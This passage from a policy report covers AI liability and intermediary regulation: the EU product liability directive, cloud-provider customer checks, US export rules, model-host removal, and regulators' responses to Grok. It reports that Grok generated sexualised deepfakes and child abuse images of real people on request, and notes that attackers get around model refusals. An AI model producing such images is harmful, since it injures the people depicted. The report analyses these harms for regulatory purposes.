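The SAFE AI Act could also impose a new kind of fixed limit. The government could require developers to specify and keep to bounds on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to the models' development. A limit on growth is easier to monitor than a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of disaster, but it is only indirectly related to the danger. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem to be that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That delay would give officials some time to write good standards, but developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

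### Liability for a defective model

All these standards regulate what a developer does before anyone gets hurt. EU product liability law, by contrast, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. The rules date from 1985 and were last updated in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament.

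The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A patient injured by a wrong dose has to show that the notes product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.

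The start-up is the manufacturer of the notes product, and the foundation model is a component of it. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective. If the model drops decimal points and the start-up sells the product without noticing, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The hospital doctor who signed the note without reading it may also have been negligent, but this doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient.

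A component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the model works as well as its developer promised, and the error reaches the patient because the start-up built no dose check, the developer can argue that the product's design is at fault. Developers will often argue this, and courts will have to decide how many errors a model can make before the model itself counts as defective. Fine-tuning by the start-up makes that decision even harder.

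The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent rule in the old directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's normal practice. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the defence just by showing that neither it nor its competitors had tested for dropped decimal points. Member states can withhold the defence under certain conditions.

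This defence excuses a developer only if it couldn't have known about a defect, so being unable to fix a known defect is no excuse. Developers know that language models sometimes misstate numbers and that attackers sometimes get around refusals, so they would have to argue that these weaknesses aren't defects because nobody is entitled to expect a perfect model. That argument may be reasonable for a chatbot with a clear warning, but it is much less so for a product sold for recording drug doses.

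The defence also depends on control, because it considers what anyone could have discovered while the manufacturer still controlled the product, a period that can continue after the sale. Januschewsky notes that faulty updates and missing security updates can also create liability while the manufacturer controls the software. The developer of a hosted model therefore has to keep up with new discoveries. The developer of an open-weight model may lose control on the day it publishes the model, which makes its defence easier. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a start-up that uses such a model may have to compensate the patient on its own.

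The directive imposes liability only for certain kinds of damage. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. People can also claim for some damage to property and data, but businesses can't claim under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover the cost of the break-in.

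The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the value chain. The recent incidents have revived calls for such a law, including calls to cover harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split. One Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." American legislators are having a similar debate. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

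Even the strictest liability rule has little effect on a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the company in the worked example is worth $1 billion. It can't lose more than that, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion claim costs it only about $1 million a year on average. The simpler safeguard, which halves the risk for $2 million a year, would save society an average of $5 million a year but save the company only $500,000. With liability alone, the company would therefore have too little financial reason to buy even a safeguard that reasonable care plainly requires. The government would have to require the safeguard in advance or make the company insure against the whole loss.

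## Duties for cloud providers, model hosts and platforms

A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe, or that ignores the law, still depends on other companies to rent it chips and to distribute its model or show people what the model makes. These intermediaries are firms that others need in order to train, run or reach a model, but that don't train the model themselves or apply it to a particular use. The main examples are cloud providers, model hosts, app stores and social networks.

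Whether an intermediary should have duties depends on what it can observe and what it can stop. A duty to watch customers also lets a firm learn their secrets, and some of those customers may be its competitors. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic while selling a rival model.

### What a cloud provider can tell

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers should protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers report to the government, and cut off the ones that break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The proposal covers only customers that use enough computing power for frontier AI.

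| What a regulator may want to know | Whether a cloud provider can tell |
|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Usually, though a determined customer can hide behind false details |
| How much compute the customer used | Yes, from billing records |
| Whether a large job is training a model or running one | Probably, from patterns of chip and network activity |
| What data the model learned from, or which safety tests it passed | Not without looking at the customer's code or data |

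Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider knows that the customer didn't train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 on those chips. But the customer could have trained one model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, or ten models well below it.

The provider has to look at how the chips behaved to tell these apart. A single large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which a program recognised ten kinds of AI model from such signals with 95% accuracy, but they warn that real data centres are messier than the test conditions. If ten of a provider's 1,000 large jobs each month were frontier training runs, even a program that was wrong only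 5% of the time would flag about 50 other jobs along with nine or ten of the training runs. The paper therefore suggests asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the signals, and investigating only when the two don't match.

A customer could still split its work among several providers, as money launderers split large payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Providers would need a common reporting format to detect this.

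The more serious limitation is that a provider sees the size of a job but not its content. The biology start-up's model took 10^24 FLOP, about a month's work for 1,000 chips. Its provider would see a medium-sized training run but would not know that the data consisted of pathogen genomes. Someone who downloads the 400-billion-parameter example model can run a compressed copy on one server with eight chips, and would look like any other small customer. Cloud records could help a regulator find a large developer that had failed to register, but would be little help in finding a small dangerous model. New hardware may eventually let customers prove what data they used without showing it to anyone.

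A cloud provider can easily cut off a customer but not a single model, because it can't normally see which model is running. If it closed the hospital-notes start-up's account over a single fault, every hospital using the product would lose it at once. In most cases the provider would do better to tell a regulator. But it has to handle some of the security itself, because a developer that rents chips can't guard the building they are in. According to Heim and colleagues, providers' present defences are probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves if customers also protect themselves, but not hackers backed by a government.

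The loss of privacy is tolerable as long as the duties cover only a few very large corporate customers. It would grow quickly if a regulator lowered the threshold far enough to include the biology start-up. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that run their own data centres, so that none could avoid them by calling its computing internal. But when a developer keeps records on itself, the regulator has no independent check.

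### America's unfinished know-your-customer rule

The American version of this idea began as a measure against hacking. The Record reports that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers so that their attacks appear to come from inside the country. An executive order in January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reporting on the training of large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two requirements in a rule proposed that January.

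American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including whoever ultimately owned them, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The industry objected to the cost and argued that skilled attackers would pass the checks with fake identities. The second objection is strong for a hacker who rents one server but much weaker for frontier training. Renting 10,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour costs $48 million, and a provider can afford to investigate a customer spending that much.

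The bigger weakness was that the rule covered only foreign customers. An American company could have trained a dangerous model on American servers without anyone filing a report. Heim and colleagues wanted the rule to also cover domestic customers above the frontier threshold.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have adopted or withdrawn it since. President Trump's repeal of the 2023 order removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order is still in effect, and a presidential notice on govinfo extended the national emergency it relies on beyond April 2026. So the department could probably still finalize the identity checks, but it would need new authority for the AI reports.

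In November 2026 the department turned to export controls to regulate cloud computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the controls had until then restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting the same chips to a Chinese company. The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers at that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

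The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the rate used above, they would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year, so a customer below the threshold would need more than a year to train a model the EU presumes to carry systemic risk.

Data centres now have to find out who owns their customers, which was half of the 2024 proposal. But the licence depends on where the customer comes from, not on what it trains. A Chinese company may need a licence to build a film recommender, while a European company can train a model on pathogen genomes without one. The rule may serve national security, but it doesn't replace a duty to report large training runs.

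### What removal from a host or app store can achieve

A model host can see more than a cloud provider, because the files on its site are public. It can read the description, run the model and count the downloads without intruding much on anyone's privacy. Its main power is to remove a model from its site.

How much removing a model achieves depends on the harm. Suppose someone publishes a version of an image model that undresses people in photos, and 500 people download it each day. If the host removes it after four days, it will have been downloaded 2,000 times, compared with 182,500 times after a year without removal. If a quarter of the people who arrive too late find a copy elsewhere, the total rises to about 47,000, which is still nearly three quarters lower. Removal is worthwhile here because the number of victims grows with the number of users.

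Removing a model after it is listed would do very little if the model helps with biological weapons, because an attacker needs only one copy. The host has to address that risk before it lists the model. It could ask anyone who uploads a modified version of a highly capable model for the results of a short test that checks for refusals and dangerous abilities, and rerun the test on a sample of uploads. It could also block exact copies of models it has already removed, though changing a single parameter would defeat a check that only compares files.

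These duties would reduce openness and competition. A host that faced heavy fines for listing a dangerous model but none for refusing a harmless one would probably turn away small developers and researchers whose work it had no time to examine.

App stores have a similar power over finished products. Apple and Google run the two main ones, so a product that both reject is hard to get onto phones, though people can often use the same service through a web browser. Both companies also sell their own AI products, which is a reason to let a rejected rival appeal to someone outside the company.

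### Who acted over Grok

With the chatbot Grok, one group of companies operated at almost every layer of the stack. Elon Musk's company xAI trained the model, built the chatbot and, in 2025, bought the social network X. X embedded a version of Grok in its platform, and CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that this gave the model's images a much wider audience.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Another group, AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts from the last week of December that mentioned Grok. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images it studied contained people in "minimal attire", and 81%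 of those people appeared to be women.

Several authorities responded, under laws aimed at different layers:

| Authority | Law | Target | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | X as a platform | 12 January 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X as a platform | 26 January 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator | Data protection law | X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok | 3 February 2026 |
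| Two American state attorneys general | Consumer protection claims | Musk's companies, over Grok's design | 23 November 2026 |

Britain's Online Safety Act left a gap in the regulation of AI-generated images. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the act covers content that users share with one another, search results and pornography. An image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, without searching the internet, is generally outside the act unless it is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the images on its network, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. Its power over the same image made by the same model would depend on which website the user had open. A duty on the platform doesn't cover the stage at which a developer could have prevented the harm.

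The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right, because otherwise platforms could leave other parts of their services out of their assessments too.

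Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and by 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The group of companies that owned both the model and the platform could add safeguards within days, so it could have added them before launch. Despite these measures, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still available on Grok.

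Penalties have been slower. The Commission's case was still open on 3 December, and Ofcom doesn't appear to have reached a decision on Grok either. Ofcom's public warning to X in October mostly concerned hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok. Twelve days later, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a claim against xAI by the Labour MP Jess Asato, who wants the court to order permanent safeguards. Both kinds of case can be justified, because someone who asks for an illegal image deserves punishment whatever the developer did. But punishing users one at a time is a weak way to prevent the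 harm, since a person who wants the image, like the attacker in the weapon example, will not stop it from being made.

The American lawsuits concern decisions Musk's companies made before any user typed a request. The attorneys general argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

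### The EU's ban

The scandal also changed the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament made a ban on these systems a condition of agreeing to the AI Omnibus, as The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The EU ban on "nudification" apps covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes three prohibitions. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such material, or any other system that lacks reasonable safeguards against making it. A deployer may not use a system to make it.

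The second part is the important one for Grok. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text also covers systems that weren't designed to undress people. A ban limited to tools with that primary purpose, as The Next Web described it, would have missed a general chatbot. The final ban therefore works partly as a minimum safety requirement for application builders, though nobody yet knows which safeguards the authorities will accept. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

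Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or should have enforced its existing provisions. On X, the ban overlaps with the Digital Services Act, because one company group now has to prevent the same images under both laws. But the ban also covers private chats and small apps that have no connection to a very large platform. Slow enforcement is a better reason to speed up the Commission's case against X than to leave those other services uncovered.

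### The same harm with separate firms

Suppose instead that a developer publishes an open-weight image model, and an unaffiliated start-up builds a photo-editing app on it. A cloud firm runs the app, an app store distributes it, and users post the results on an unrelated social network. One user makes a fake nude image of a classmate with the app.

The start-up has the main duty under the EU's ban because it supplied the system. If it advertised the app as a way to undress people, it broke the first part of the ban, and if it sold an ordinary photo editor without safeguards, it broke the second. The person who targeted the classmate is probably not a deployer, since the AI Act leaves out people who use AI for personal purposes, so criminal law has to deal with the user. The developer can argue that it published a model, not a system. If the model is too small to carry systemic risk, the developer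 may then have no duty under the act to prevent these images.

A national authority, not the AI Office, would normally supervise the start-up, but the greater problem is that no single firm has all the relevant information unless the law makes them share it. The social network sees the image and receives the complaint, but may not know which app made the image. The start-up could block the next request but never sees the post. At X, the same group had both pieces of information and still didn't act in time. The network should have to pass verified complaints to the app's maker where it can identify one, and to the app store if the maker does nothing. The store can then remove the app, and the cloud firm can close the account if the start-up continues through its website.

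Each of these steps gives the start-up a reason to respond, and together they help when it is tiny, anonymous or abroad. They would add much less in the Grok case, where the company that received the complaints could also have changed the chatbot.

### Protection or duplication

An intermediary adds protection when it has information that the developer and the application builder lack, or can take action that they can't or won't take. For example, cloud providers hold billing records that are independent of the developer, and social networks receive reports from victims. Requiring intermediaries to assess the model itself usually doesn't add protection, because they would mostly repeat someone else's work with less information. A cloud provider assessing weapons risk would need the developer's test results, and an app store measuring dose errors would need the start-up's recordings from the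 hospital.

It is often better to have the intermediary check that another company has done its duty. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could refuse to rent chips for a very large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government. The provider wouldn't need to assess the model itself. Similarly, an app store could ask the hospital-notes start-up for its published error rate before listing the product. These checks take little work, but they are only reliable if the documents are accurate.

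A second filter helps only if it catches images that the first one misses. If an app's filter misses 1,000 illegal images and the social network uses the same filter, the network will miss all 1,000 again. A different filter that catches half of them would leave 500, and reports from victims would reduce the number further. But the application builder may then relax its own filter because the network has to remove illegal images anyway, as the developer does in Laufer and colleagues' game. Removing an image is a poor substitute for preventing it, since people may have seen and saved it long before the network finds it. The law should therefore hold the application builder to its full duty however good the network's filter is.
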